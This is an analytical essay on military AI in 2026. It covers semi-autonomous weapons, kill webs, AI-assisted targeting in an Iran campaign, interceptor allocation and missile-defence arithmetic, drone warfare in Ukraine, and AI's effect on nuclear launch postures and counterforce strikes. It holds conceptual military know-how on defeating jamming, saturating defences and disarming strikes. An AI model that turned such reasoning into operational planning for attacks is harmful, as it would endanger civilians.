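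In the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Golden Horde Colosseum*, the weapons count as "semi-autonomous" because a person selects the targets, or groups of targets, before launch. The broader the groups, the more the software decides. It has little to decide if the list names two particular launchers, but a weapon allowed to attack any air-defence radar in a valley would be hard to distinguish from an autonomous one.

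### Kill webs

In a simple kill chain, one sensor finds targets for one weapon. A kill web is a network that lets many sensors pass targets to many weapons. The ground station that redirected the Golden Horde bombs was a small example, and the laboratory presented it as a link to the network the Pentagon wants to build across all its forces. American officials say China is building kill webs too.

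Suppose an attacker has three scout drones and three missile launchers, and each has a 50% chance of surviving the enemy's first strike. If each launcher can use data only from its own drone, the chance that at least one complete pair survives is 58%. If a network, known as a kill web, lets any drone guide any launcher, the attacker needs only one survivor of each kind, and the chance rises to 77%. But the 77% figure assumes that the network survives. If the chance of that is less than about three in four, the separate pairs do better. An enemy facing a kill web therefore has a strong reason to attack the web's satellites and radio links early.

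### AI targeting in the Iran war

A kill web needs targets as well as weapons, and the United States has used AI most for choosing targets. Its campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026 and relied on the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Maven began in 2017 as a project to pick out objects in drone footage. By 2026 it was combining some 170 sources of information, according to Shanahan, who spoke on the Council on Foreign Relations panel.

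*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains how commanders use the Maven system. Maven shows enemy positions on a single display, identifies the friendly unit best placed to attack each one, and suggests a route and munition. Since late 2024 it has included Anthropic's language model Claude, which helps commanders list targets by type and rank them. After a strike, Maven can process damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic from supplying the military because the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

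Maven is a decision aid, not a weapon. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now! that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. He also said that AI could cut some processes from hours or days to seconds.

According to the White House, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the campaign. In *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told Congress that Maven and a related data system made this possible and cut targeting times "from days into seconds". The same statement says that coordinating targets across the region went from weeks to hours, so "days into seconds" probably describes only some steps. Just Security cites reports that the military selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what it could have processed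 before Maven.

A simple calculation shows why such an increase worries critics. Suppose that analysts take three hours to find a target and one hour to check it. If software found targets instantly, the same staff could process four times as many. To process ten times as many, they would have to cut the checking from an hour to 24 minutes. A commander could instead keep the number of targets the same and give analysts four hours to check each one. But Shanahan said that in every American war, commanders start asking for more targets after about two weeks, and he feared that reviewers would end up rubber-stamping them.

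Feldstein estimated that a thousand strikes a day would leave about seventy seconds for each decision. The figure is an average interval between strikes, which works out to about 86 seconds, and nobody has measured how long the reviews took. Ten teams working in parallel would have had over 14 minutes per target. Many of the first day's targets had also been on standing lists for years, which should have left plenty of time to check them.

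A strike on the first day, 28 February, shows how badly those checks could fail. An American cruise missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. A letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) puts the reported toll at 175 or more, including about 120 children. American officials told the New York Times that an investigation had found the United States responsible. The Office of Senator Kaine (2026) wrote that the school was on lists of verified targets, allegedly because the Defense Intelligence Agency still recorded it as part of a military base, and that an analyst had reportedly questioned this in 2019. In July senators were still demanding the full investigation.

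It is unclear whether AI contributed. Klare reports that, according to a preliminary military assessment, the building was added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But officials told the New York Times in March that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Shanahan agreed, but stressed that he had few facts and was relying on 36 years of experience. He thought people had missed the mistake in an existing database. Both accounts could be true if software drew on a database that was already wrong. AI would then not have created the error, though the pace of the campaign may have made it harder to catch. Shanahan also suggested that AI could one day prevent such mistakes, for instance by flagging that a public map shows a school at the site.

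The dispute returned to Washington on 16 September 2026, when the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body, held a hearing on military AI. The witnesses included Feldstein, along with an ethicist, a Ukrainian policy researcher and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). Their main warning was that human approval may not guarantee control when AI recommends the targets and shortens the time to intervene (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

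That warning is plausible given the experiments on automation bias, but it does not establish that reviewers approved targets in Iran that they should have rejected. Testing it would require data on how long reviews took, how often reviewers rejected targets, and how many approved targets were wrong. Feldstein told the Council on Foreign Relations panel that the error rate was either classified or had never been calculated. News reports have put the rate for similar Israeli systems in Gaza at about 10%. The same rate in Iran would mean about 1,300 wrong targets, but nobody has shown that Maven performed as badly, or that people working without it would have done better.

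### What exists in late 2026

| | Used in war | Tested or demonstrated | Announced or claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI-assisted targeting; attack drones with autonomous anti-jamming | Golden Horde bombs; small-drone swarms | A command for autonomous warfare |
| China | Nothing comparable, since China has not been at war | Large groups of drones; a small civilian swarm | Aircraft that release swarms |
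| Russia | Drones that reportedly find targets without an operator | Little that outsiders can check | Missiles that share targets in a volley |

The Pentagon's main swarm project is Swarm Forge, which Stanley describes as semi-autonomous and still in testing. A new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, is working on it and on software to coordinate large swarms. Stanley mentions "multi-billion-dollar investments" in uncrewed systems but does not say how much goes to swarms. The US Army flew what it called a swarm at Fort Bragg on the day of the September hearing. A published photograph shows drones lined up before the flight, but not whether they divided tasks in the air. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has told Congress that he plans a separate command for autonomous warfare, according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian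 Protections*.

Evidence about China comes mostly from state media, parades and companies promoting their products. Chinese media have promoted the Jiu Tian, a large jet drone, as a carrier that could release a swarm in mid-air. It first flew in December 2025, which shows that the carrier works but not that the swarm does. Russia has more combat experience, and its opponents collect the wreckage of its weapons. Amy McAuliffe, a former senior CIA official, said at the Council on Foreign Relations panel that Russia was adding AI-enabled guidance to attack drones of Iranian design. Such guidance improves each drone but does not by itself enable a group to coordinate as a swarm. McAuliffe also said that early but credible reports indicated Russia was sending improved drones back to Iran.

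American rules do not ban autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that Shanahan said people could "parse all day long". A weapon that selects its own targets must pass two senior reviews, one before design and one before fielding. The directive is only a policy, so a future defence secretary could rewrite it. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Kelly added a provision to the Senate's defence bill that would make the directive law. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a stricter House proposal, which would require a human to make the final decision whenever the military uses lethal force.

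The directive also applies only to weapons, so it does not cover Maven. Horowitz and Kahn, who both worked on these policies at the Pentagon, stress this distinction in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*. A House subcommittee has sought separate controls on AI used for planning and target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

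### What holds these weapons back

Recognition software works best in conditions like those in its training data. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that in other conditions the software can be confidently wrong without warning, and that enemies will exploit this. The group campaigns for regulation, but few engineers would dispute this warning. A model trained on tanks in a desert may fail on tanks in snow, under netting or next to convincing decoys.

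Swarms are especially hard to test. If each of ten drones can be in one of five conditions, such as healthy, damaged or cut off from the rest, the group has nearly ten million possible combinations. Engineers can simulate many of these but test very few in flight. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that armies are adopting AI faster than they can test it and that "the battlefield has become a testing ground". Communication also gets harder as a group grows, because ten drones form 45 pairs while 100 form 4,950. Designers can let each drone contact only its neighbours, but then some will act on old information.

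Procurement may be the slowest part. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) draws on interviews and his time as an Army aviation officer. He finds that American drones still need considerable help from pilots, and that mass production would require non-Chinese parts that do not yet exist. A major war would remove many bureaucratic obstacles, but perhaps too late to build the factories and retrain the troops. Steckler also notes that AI made American airstrikes in Iran faster and more numerous without bringing strategic success.

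Jamming is a different kind of obstacle, because designers can get round it by giving the weapon more autonomy. The strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If a drone is ten kilometres from its operator and 500 metres from a jammer as powerful as the operator's transmitter, the jammer's signal is 400 times stronger at the drone than the operator's. Defenders usually put jammers close to what they are protecting, so the link is most likely to fail on the final approach, when the operator most needs to see the target.

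To resist jamming, designers can try better radios, or a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone, though a cable limits range and can snag. Otherwise they have to decide what the drone does when it loses its link to the operator. If it turns back, the enemy can protect any target with a jammer, but if it continues, nobody can call it off. An obvious compromise is to let software finish an attack that a person has already approved. But if the enemy then jams a wider area, the link will fail before the operator has found a target, and designers will have the same reason to let software look for one. Because each step is a modest response to a technical problem, a government could end up with an autonomous weapon without deciding that it wanted one.

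Underwater drones are hard to contact even without enemy interference, because radio waves barely penetrate seawater. Shanahan said that the Pentagon was working on ways to update the AI on them during a mission, since a model's performance drifts in new conditions. Until that works, an underwater drone may have to act on software that its owners know is out of date.

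## How large attacks push defenders to automate

An attack can overwhelm a defence by using up its interceptors or by leaving its crew too little time to fire them. Better software makes interceptors last longer without changing who approves a shot, but it saves time mostly by firing without human approval.

### Forty missiles against fifty interceptors

Suppose 40 missiles are flying towards an airbase that has 50 interceptors, each with an 80% chance of destroying its target. A crew used to small attacks fires two interceptors at each missile, so each missile they fire at has a 4% chance of surviving. The crew runs out of interceptors after firing at 25 missiles. On average, one of those 25 gets through, along with the 15 that nobody fired at, for a total of 16.

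A decision aid that counted the whole volley first would assign one interceptor to each of the 40 missiles and use the remaining ten as second shots. On average, six of the 30 missiles targeted once would get through, along with 0.4 of the ten targeted twice, for a total of 6.4. In this attack, a crew that always fired in pairs would need 70 interceptors to do as well, 20 more than with the software.

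An experienced crew could follow the same rule without software if it knew exactly 40 missiles were coming and controlled every launcher. In practice, missiles may appear on the radar one after another, and neighbouring batteries may fire at the same missile.

Having time for a second round of fire can stop even more missiles than assigning interceptors well. If the crew could fire one interceptor at each missile, see which missiles survived and fire the remaining ten interceptors at those, only about 1.5 missiles would get through on average. An attacker whose missiles are too fast for that second round gets about four times as many through without buying more.

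| Missiles | How the defender uses 50 interceptors | Missiles that get through, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Two at each missile until they run out | 16 |
| 40 | One at each missile, ten second shots at once | 6.4 |
| 40 | One at each missile, then ten at the survivors | 1.5 |
| 60 | One at each missile until they run out | 20 |

If the attacker sends 60 missiles instead of 40, about 20 get through instead of 6.4, even if the defender assigns its interceptors well. The first ten extra missiles add only 3.6 to the number that get through, because the defender can fire interceptors at them that it would otherwise have used as second shots. The next ten add ten, because the defender has no interceptors left. To bring the number back down to 6.4, the defender would need 95 interceptors, so it would have to add 45 to offset 20 extra missiles.

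### Six approvals in a minute

The example so far assumes that the crew has time to fire every interceptor. If the 40 missiles arrive within 60 seconds and a person needs ten seconds to check a track and approve an engagement, that person can approve only six. Even with two interceptors per approval, about 34 missiles get through while 38 interceptors remain unfired. Letting the software fire without individual approval would save the base from about 28 missiles, compared with about ten for good assignment.

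The commander could add operators. Seven could approve 42 engagements in a minute if no two approved the same one, but an attacker can probably add missiles faster than an army can train crews. One officer could instead approve the whole volley as a group in ten seconds, but would have no time to examine any single track.

The next step is to let the system fire while a person watches and can stop it. The supervisor still needs ten seconds to check a track, so they can check only six of the 40. If one of the 40 is an airliner and the supervisor picks tracks at random, the chance of checking it in time is 15%, or 10% in a volley of 60. Software could improve those odds by showing the most doubtful tracks first, but that would not help if it had misclassified the airliner with high confidence.

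Officers can write rules for the system in advance. A rule might allow it to attack anything that approaches from the sea below 100 metres, faster than 200 metres a second and outside the civilian air corridors. Officers have days to think about the rule, but they never see the object it will apply to.

Earlier detection would let people keep approving shots. Forty approvals take 400 seconds, so one person could make them all if the radar detected the volley about seven minutes before it arrived. A ship's own radar cannot detect low-flying missiles that early. A radar 20 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying at five metres only within about 28 kilometres, and at 250 metres a second the missile covers that distance in less than two minutes.

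Faster Russian drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile fire groups from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to Katola (2026) in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*. If each approval takes ten seconds, that reduces the number a crew can make from six to none.

### When both sides are shooting

Wayne Hughes, an analyst at the US Naval Postgraduate School, devised a simple model of two fleets that fire missiles at each other. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, gives the losses from one exchange of salvoes as:

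ΔA = (βB − a₃A) / a₁

ΔB = (αA − b₃B) / b₁

A and B are the numbers of ships in the two fleets, and ΔA is the number of A's ships that B's salvo puts out of action. Each B ship fires β well-aimed missiles, each A ship shoots down a₃ of the incoming missiles, and a₁ hits put one A ship out of action. In the second equation, α, b₃ and b₁ are the corresponding values for A's salvo against B.

In a battle between two fleets of four ships, A and B, each ship can fire eight missiles and shoot down six, and two hits disable it. If B fires 32 missiles, A shoots down 24 and the other eight disable all four of its ships. If each ship could shoot down seven missiles, A would lose only two ships, and if it could shoot down eight, A would lose none. A small improvement in defence or a small increase in the number of missiles fired can therefore decide the battle. When each ship can shoot down only six,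 either fleet can also disable the other completely by firing first. Hughes concluded that such instability grows as a fleet's combat power increases relative to its ability to survive hits.

The model assumes that the ships in each fleet are identical, that each salvo arrives all at once and that hits spread evenly. The basic version leaves out weapon range and the search for targets, which Hughes adds later. He did not offer the model as a way to forecast battles. He cites a 1990 thesis in which T. R. Beall found that simple equations can reproduce past naval battles if the analyst knows details such as how many shots hit, but that no model, however complex, can do so without that knowledge.

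Hughes's subtraction also assumes that the defenders waste no interceptors. Fifty interceptors, each with an 80% chance of destroying its target, would then destroy 40 missiles, so the subtraction predicts that none of the 40 in the airbase example get through. On average 6.4 do, because most of the ten second shots go to missiles that the first shot has already destroyed. Against 60 missiles there are no second shots, and the subtraction gives the correct average of 20.

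Averages can also hide the risk that interceptors fail together. Michael Armstrong of Brock University compared a version of the salvo model that includes chance with detailed simulations of 486 scenarios. The simpler model was generally very accurate, but less so when missiles tended to succeed or fail together. The airbase's interceptors might, for example, all depend on the same software, which works perfectly in four attacks out of five and fails completely in the other. An average of eight missiles would then get through, not much worse than 6.4, but in one attack out of five all 40 would. A defender who runs all its batteries on one automated system takes on more of this risk.

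### What each shot costs

A defender can also stop nearly every weapon and still run short. In the Red Sea, warships shot down hundreds of drones from Yemen's Houthi movement, using interceptors that cost about a hundred times as much as the drones. Gopalaswamy and Dant write that the ships "lost the exchange while winning every engagement". The price gap was wider in the 2026 Iran war. A Shahed-136 attack drone costs about $20,000 to make, according to IBTimes UK's *$20K Drones Vs. $4M Patriot Missiles*. American forces were firing at such drones with Patriot interceptors priced at $4 million each (Cronkite News, 2026), about 200 times as much.

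Whether a single shot is worth firing depends on the damage it is likely to prevent, not on the ratio of the interceptor's price to the drone's. A $4 million interceptor with an 80% chance of success is worth firing if the drone would otherwise do more than $5 million of damage, and a large radar costs far more than that. The ratio matters over weeks, when the defender has to replace the interceptors it fires.

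The United States, Israel and the Gulf states fired almost 4,200 defensive munitions in the first 16 days of the war, according to a count by the British think tank RUSI cited in The New Arab's *US missile defences may take years to rebuild after Iran war* (2026). The United States alone used 1,430 of its 2,330 Patriots, according to an estimate by the think tank CSIS cited in the Libertarian Institute's *US Used Over Half of Its Advanced Missile Interceptors During Iran War* (2026). After fighting resumed in the summer, Park put the remaining stock below 1,000 in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* and warned that defenders might have to take more risks. Israel may already have begun to do so. Fox News describes a report that found signs of rationing, including decisions not to intercept some cluster munitions.

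Attackers run out of weapons too, especially ballistic missiles. In the June 2025 war Iran fired 574 medium-range missiles at Israel, a third to a half of its stock, and hit populated areas about 57 times, according to JINSA (2025), an American think tank that favours close military ties with Israel. JINSA estimates that the missiles cost $1.1 billion to $6.6 billion in total, or roughly $19 million to $116 million per hit. Attackers have a clear cost advantage over defenders when they use cheap drones, but a much less clear one when they use ballistic missiles.

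When interceptors are scarce, defenders have more reason to use software to assign them to targets. Good assignment saved 20 interceptors in the airbase example, which would be worth $80 million if they were Patriots. Scarcity also pushes defenders towards cheap interceptors, which they have to launch in large numbers, often with a pilot for each.

### Ukraine, month by month

In Ukraine, attackers and defenders have adapted to each other faster than in any other war. Near the front, jamming cut pilots off from their small attack drones, so engineers added software that steers the drone over the last 100 to 1,000 metres (Breaking Defense, 2025). CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) found that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. Crews then needed one or two drones for a target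 that used to take eight or nine.

Those figures come from interviews with officials and manufacturers, some of whom were selling the technology. A strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target could count as a success. The software was also rare. Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024, the year it began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones. People still made the decision to attack.

By November 2025 pilots were relying more on AI guidance. Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) quotes one who said that a strike on an apparent tank 20 kilometres away would have been impossible without it. In July 2026 the Russian drones over Zaporizhzhia were looking for their own targets, with no link to an operator. Within about two years, some drones had gone from steering themselves towards targets picked by a person to picking their own.

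The contest over Ukraine's cities has moved faster still. Russia attacks them with long-range Shahed-type drones, and Ukraine has built small interceptor drones to chase them down. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) traces the contest up to October. *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) and *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) give later figures, but both rely on Ukrainian officials, whose counts outsiders cannot easily check.

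| 2026 | Step | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| March | Ukraine scales up its interceptor drones | Nearly 55% more sorties than in February |
| May | Russia sends drones in mass waves | 2,500 launched from 11 to 17 May |
| By May | Interceptor drones take a growing toll | More than 3,500 Russian drones destroyed |
| June | Russia turns to jet-powered drones | About 350 launched |
| July | Russia sends many more jets | About 1,500 launched |
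| September | Many jets evade the defences | 2,730 launched, about 55% intercepted |
| 22–28 November | Ukraine's defences improve | About 1,100 jets launched, 77% shot down |
| 6 December | Ukraine's commander-in-chief gives a new rate | At least 80% of jets stopped |

The interception rate rose steeply in the autumn, but the number of jets that got past the defenders hardly changed because Russia launched more of them. About 1,230 got through in September, or 287 a week. In the last full week of November, 255 got through, and Russia launched about 77% more than in an average September week. One week may not be typical, but it illustrates how an attacker can offset a better defence by launching more.

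Ukraine's interceptor drones probably explain why Russia launched so many jet-powered drones in 2026. The jets came in large numbers soon after the interceptors did. *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving* (Altman, 2026) describes how the Geran-4 uses speed and altitude to evade Ukraine's cheap interceptors. The fastest of these typically reached only 300 to 400 kilometres an hour, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Jet-powered drones outpace Ukrainian defenses*. The interceptors probably don't explain why the jet design existed, because Iran had shown a jet-powered Shahed in 2023, before Ukraine had such interceptors in any number.

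Ukraine has responded partly with more automation. By July, companies were racing to develop faster interceptors (Bryan-Low, 2026, *As Russia deploys jet-powered Shaheds, companies turn to faster interceptor drones*, Reuters). The upgraded Zirka interceptor, which has since brought down a jet drone, uses software to detect, track and steer towards its target, while the crew mostly manages the closing speed (Zoria, 2026, *A hobby computer, a cheap airframe, and a Russian jet drone*). Near Kyiv, AI-guided gun turrets fire clouds of shrapnel at jet drones on their final approach, according to an expert in NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026). The defence minister has also discussed linking different surface-to-air missile systems into a single network (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026, *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than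 8,000 air targets in October*), which could stop batteries from wasting shots on the same target.

Nobody has shown that this automation caused the improvement. The commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said that F-16 fighters, which carry a pilot, accounted for 40% of the jets that Ukraine shot down, and that the fighters were short of air-to-air missiles. If the missiles run out, Ukraine will have to depend more on interceptors that guide themselves to the target.

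### Could cheap defences slow the cycle?

Ukraine's defenders have mostly won against ordinary propeller-driven Shaheds. Drapatyi put the interception rate at 95% to 100%, depending on the weather, and called these drones "no longer a problem for us". According to the online publication Broad Horizon, interceptor drones costing $1,000 to $2,500 accounted for more than 70% of Shahed kills.

At such prices, defence becomes cheaper than attack. In the airbase example, 20 extra missiles forced the defender to buy 45 more interceptors. If the attacker used $20,000 drones instead, the extra 20 would cost $400,000. Forty-five Patriots would cost the defender $180 million, but 45 interceptor drones at $2,500 each would cost $112,500, assuming they hit as often as Patriots. The attacker would then have good reason to stop adding drones of the same kind.

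Within weeks, however, Russia switched to a faster drone, probably in response, and the cheap interceptors lost much of their value until Ukraine could build better ones. A defender with 95 cheap interceptors also has more launches to approve in the same 60 seconds than one with 50 expensive ones.

Lasers have a similar limitation. A laser shot costs little beyond the electricity, but Gopalaswamy and Dant point out that the beam must stay on one target for seconds before it can move to another. If each target takes five seconds, one laser can engage 12 in a minute, and the airbase would need four lasers to deal with 40 missiles in that time. A person who needs ten seconds to approve each shot would leave even one laser idle half the time. Cheap interceptors and lasers could therefore slow the race in numbers while strengthening the case for automatic fire.

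### What carries over to nuclear powers

Ukraine can survive the weapons that get through, though they kill many civilians. Fenbert cites United Nations figures showing that the civilian death toll in October 2026 was 95% higher than a year earlier. A government defending its cities against nuclear warheads cannot plan to let any through. In the airbase example, assigning interceptors well stops about 34 of 40 missiles, but the chance of stopping all 40 is roughly one in 1,200. Even with 120 interceptors, three for each missile, at least one missile would get through more than a quarter of the time. A government defending missile silos can tolerate more losses, since it could still retaliate with the surviving missiles.

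Success against drones is also weak evidence that a country can stop ballistic missiles. Ukraine stopped only 26, or 8%, of the ballistic and hypersonic missiles Russia fired from September to November, according to NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). Ukraine is short of suitable interceptors, so a richer country might do much better. In the Iran war, Patriot crews reportedly stopped more than 90% of the drones and ballistic missiles they faced. But intercontinental warheads are faster than any of these weapons, and no country has ever had to stop a large volley of them.

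The Ukrainian cycle is fast because the fighting is constant. Crews learn every night what works, and engineers can change a design in response. Nuclear rivals at peace have to guess how each other's weapons would perform, so they might react more slowly and to the wrong threat. Steckler adds that decades of military superiority have left the United States with habits and procedures that make it hard to adopt AI quickly.

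Smaller wars can affect the great powers by giving them weapons to copy. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue that such wars serve as testing grounds and are likely to speed up military competition in AI, though they do not estimate by how much. They add that this may or may not make a great-power war more likely, depending partly on whether the new technology favours attack or defence.

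The shortage of time applies most directly to warships and airbases, which conventional missiles and drones would attack in any war between the United States and China or Russia. If 40 missiles arrived within a minute, an officer who needed ten seconds to approve each engagement could approve only six. Commanders would have to decide before the war whether the software may fire at the other 34 without approval.

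## How faster and more accurate weapons lead to hair-trigger postures

A government that plans to launch nuclear missiles on warning accepts the risk that a false alarm could start a war. It usually takes that risk because it fears its missiles will not survive if it waits. That fear grows when a rival gains weapons that find and destroy missiles faster, even if the rival never intends to strike first.

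### The launch threshold

A leader who receives a warning can make two mistakes: launching when no attack is coming, or waiting when one is. Let C be the harm done by a mistaken launch, and V the extra harm of waiting through a real attack, compared with launching before it lands. If p is the probability that the attack is real, launching has an expected cost of (1 − p)C and waiting has an expected cost of pV. Launching therefore looks better when pV > (1 − p)C, which is the same as

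p > C / (C + V)

If C is 100 and V is 1, launching looks better only to a leader who is more than 99% sure of an attack. That threshold falls to 80% if V is 25 and to 50% if V is 100. In the earlier example of a severe crisis, an alarm from the poorer warning system had a 91% chance of being real. Launching on that alarm would look better if V were 25 but not if V were 1.

V measures what the state loses by holding its fire, mainly the missiles that the attack destroys on the ground. Without those missiles, the state may be unable to hit the enemy's remaining weapons or deter a second wave. V is much smaller than the total damage of an attack, because most of that damage happens whatever the leader does. A country whose submarines would survive loses little by waiting, so its V is small. If a rival learns to find the submarines, V rises and the threshold falls, even though the warning sensors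 are as good as before.

The formula is more useful for comparing situations than for predicting decisions. Some leaders might see no point in killing millions of people after deterrence had failed, so their V would be close to zero however few missiles survived. A low threshold can also make an attack less likely, because an enemy gains less by striking silos that may be empty when its warheads arrive.

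In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960), then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, used the same algebra for a deliberate first strike. He called the threshold the "critical risk" and applied it to a proposal to put unprotected American missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union could have destroyed most of them in a surprise attack, so they would have added little to American retaliation but much more to an American first strike. Moscow would therefore have had more reason to expect an attack and more to lose by waiting for it. Ellsberg preferred submarines and hardened or mobile missiles, which make an enemy's first strike less rewarding without adding much to one's own.

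### Fear of the other side's fear

Even without an alarm, a government in a crisis may think an attack likely because it believes its rival is frightened. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960; 1980 edition). In his example, a man goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same.

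Schelling found that such fears do not feed on each other between two calculating players who know the odds. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being surprised −0.5. Attacking a rival who would have stayed at peace leaves a side 0.5 worse off, and so does failing to attack one who strikes, so each side does better to attack only if its rival is more than 50% likely to strike. If each side has a 20% chance of attacking irrationally or by accident, both still choose to wait. If one side's chance rises above 50%, the other attacks to forestall it, and the first, foreseeing this, attacks too. The probability of war therefore either stays at the level set by irrational or accidental attacks or jumps to certainty.

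Fear can grow step by step once the model includes imperfect warning. A radar crew may mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber, and with the same equipment it can reduce one kind of error only by making more of the other. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will accept weaker evidence of one. It is then more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival a reason to accept weaker evidence too.

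Suppose that each side's chance of a mistaken launch during a crisis is 1% plus half of the other side's chance. Both chances settle at 2%. If each side instead adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, both settle at 10%, and if each adds all of it, they never settle. The condition for stability is like the one in Richardson's arms race, except that the two sides are changing their alarm criteria, which takes hours and costs nothing. Schelling also pointed out that neither side can reliably observe the other's criteria, and criteria in software are even harder to observe.

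### Finding the missiles

A rival can threaten a state's ability to retaliate by destroying its weapons, by cutting the links between those weapons and the state's leaders, or by stopping the missiles that survive. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed all three in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation.

Russia and China carry some of their nuclear missiles on large trucks, which can hide under netting, under bridges and in tunnels. Half an hour after being located, a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of that position, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. After ten minutes, the area is only about 140 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would reduce both figures. An attacker needs time to analyse a satellite image, pass on the target and fly a weapon there.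 AI can shorten the first two steps, and faster missiles can shorten the third. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) reported that the United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing their investment in finding mobile missiles.

Submarines are much harder to find. Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Winter-Levy puts the search area at tens of millions of square miles and notes that nuclear submarines are so quiet they sometimes collide underwater. Machine learning could combine faint signals from sonar, sensors that detect a steel hull's effect on the earth's magnetic field, and satellites used to search for wakes. The submarine's owner could respond by jamming the sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

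From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. In a thought experiment in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) assume that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. A decade would then bring a century's progress, and sensing could overtake the stealth of America's new Columbia-class submarines before the last of the twelve made its first deployment. But researchers would still have to build sensors and test them at sea, which software can speed up only so far.

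### Could AI make a disarming strike feasible?

An attacker has to find almost all of the defender's launchers. The table assumes that the defender has 100 launchers with one warhead each, and that each launcher survives or fails independently.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 100 | Chance that no warhead lands if defences also stop 90% of the survivors |
|---|---|---|
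| 95% | 0.6% | 61% |
| 99% | 37% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 99% |

The last column quantifies the Cold War worry that even a thin defence could stop a weakened retaliatory strike. Yet in the first row, the attacker has a 39% chance of suffering at least one nuclear explosion. In practice, the launchers' chances of survival would not be independent, because one decoy that fooled the tracking software could save dozens of them at once.

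In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, an essay set in the mid-2030s, Pimpale argues that AI could overcome these odds. Pimpale imagines a surprise attack in peacetime, when Russian and Chinese mobile launchers are in their garrisons and most submarines are in port, leaving only a few at sea to find. Missiles from nearby submarines could arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a reply. The attacker's defences would then have to stop whatever weapons survived. By Pimpale's figures, the United States has 44 interceptors against intercontinental missiles, each with a 55% chance of success, so on average they would stop about 24 warheads, while one submarine may carry as many as 200. Pimpale thinks AI could make weapons so cheap to design and produce that a superpower could afford some 100,000 interceptors in orbit.

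Pimpale expects AI to do most programming by the mid-2030s, which already looks cautious. The hardware forecast is much less certain, because a country would have to manufacture, launch and test those interceptors, and rivals would see the launches. They could respond by sending more submarines to sea or keeping launchers on the road. Pimpale replies that a country with better AI would overcome each countermeasure faster than its rivals could invent new ones, and estimates that it would gain the upper hand in two to five years. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), a shorter version of the argument, therefore makes the danger depend on a large lead in AI.

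The command system may be an easier target. The summary *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* notes that better targeting does not help against a bunker 700 metres underground, but the networks connecting the bunker to the weapons are more exposed. A cyberattack might delay a response long enough for the attacker to destroy more launchers. American planning already combines cyberattacks with air and missile strikes. The New Republic describes a policy known as "left of launch", which aims to use strikes, cyberattacks or sabotage to stop an enemy's missiles before they take off.

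No attacker could rehearse a disarming strike or a cyberattack against the real target, so Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that any president would trust software to locate every Chinese weapon. This is a good reason to think that AI will not soon tempt a government into a deliberate first strike on a large arsenal. It is less reassuring to the potential victim, which may loosen its launch rules if it thinks there is a one in ten chance that its missiles would not survive, even though an attacker would need to be nearly certain of success.

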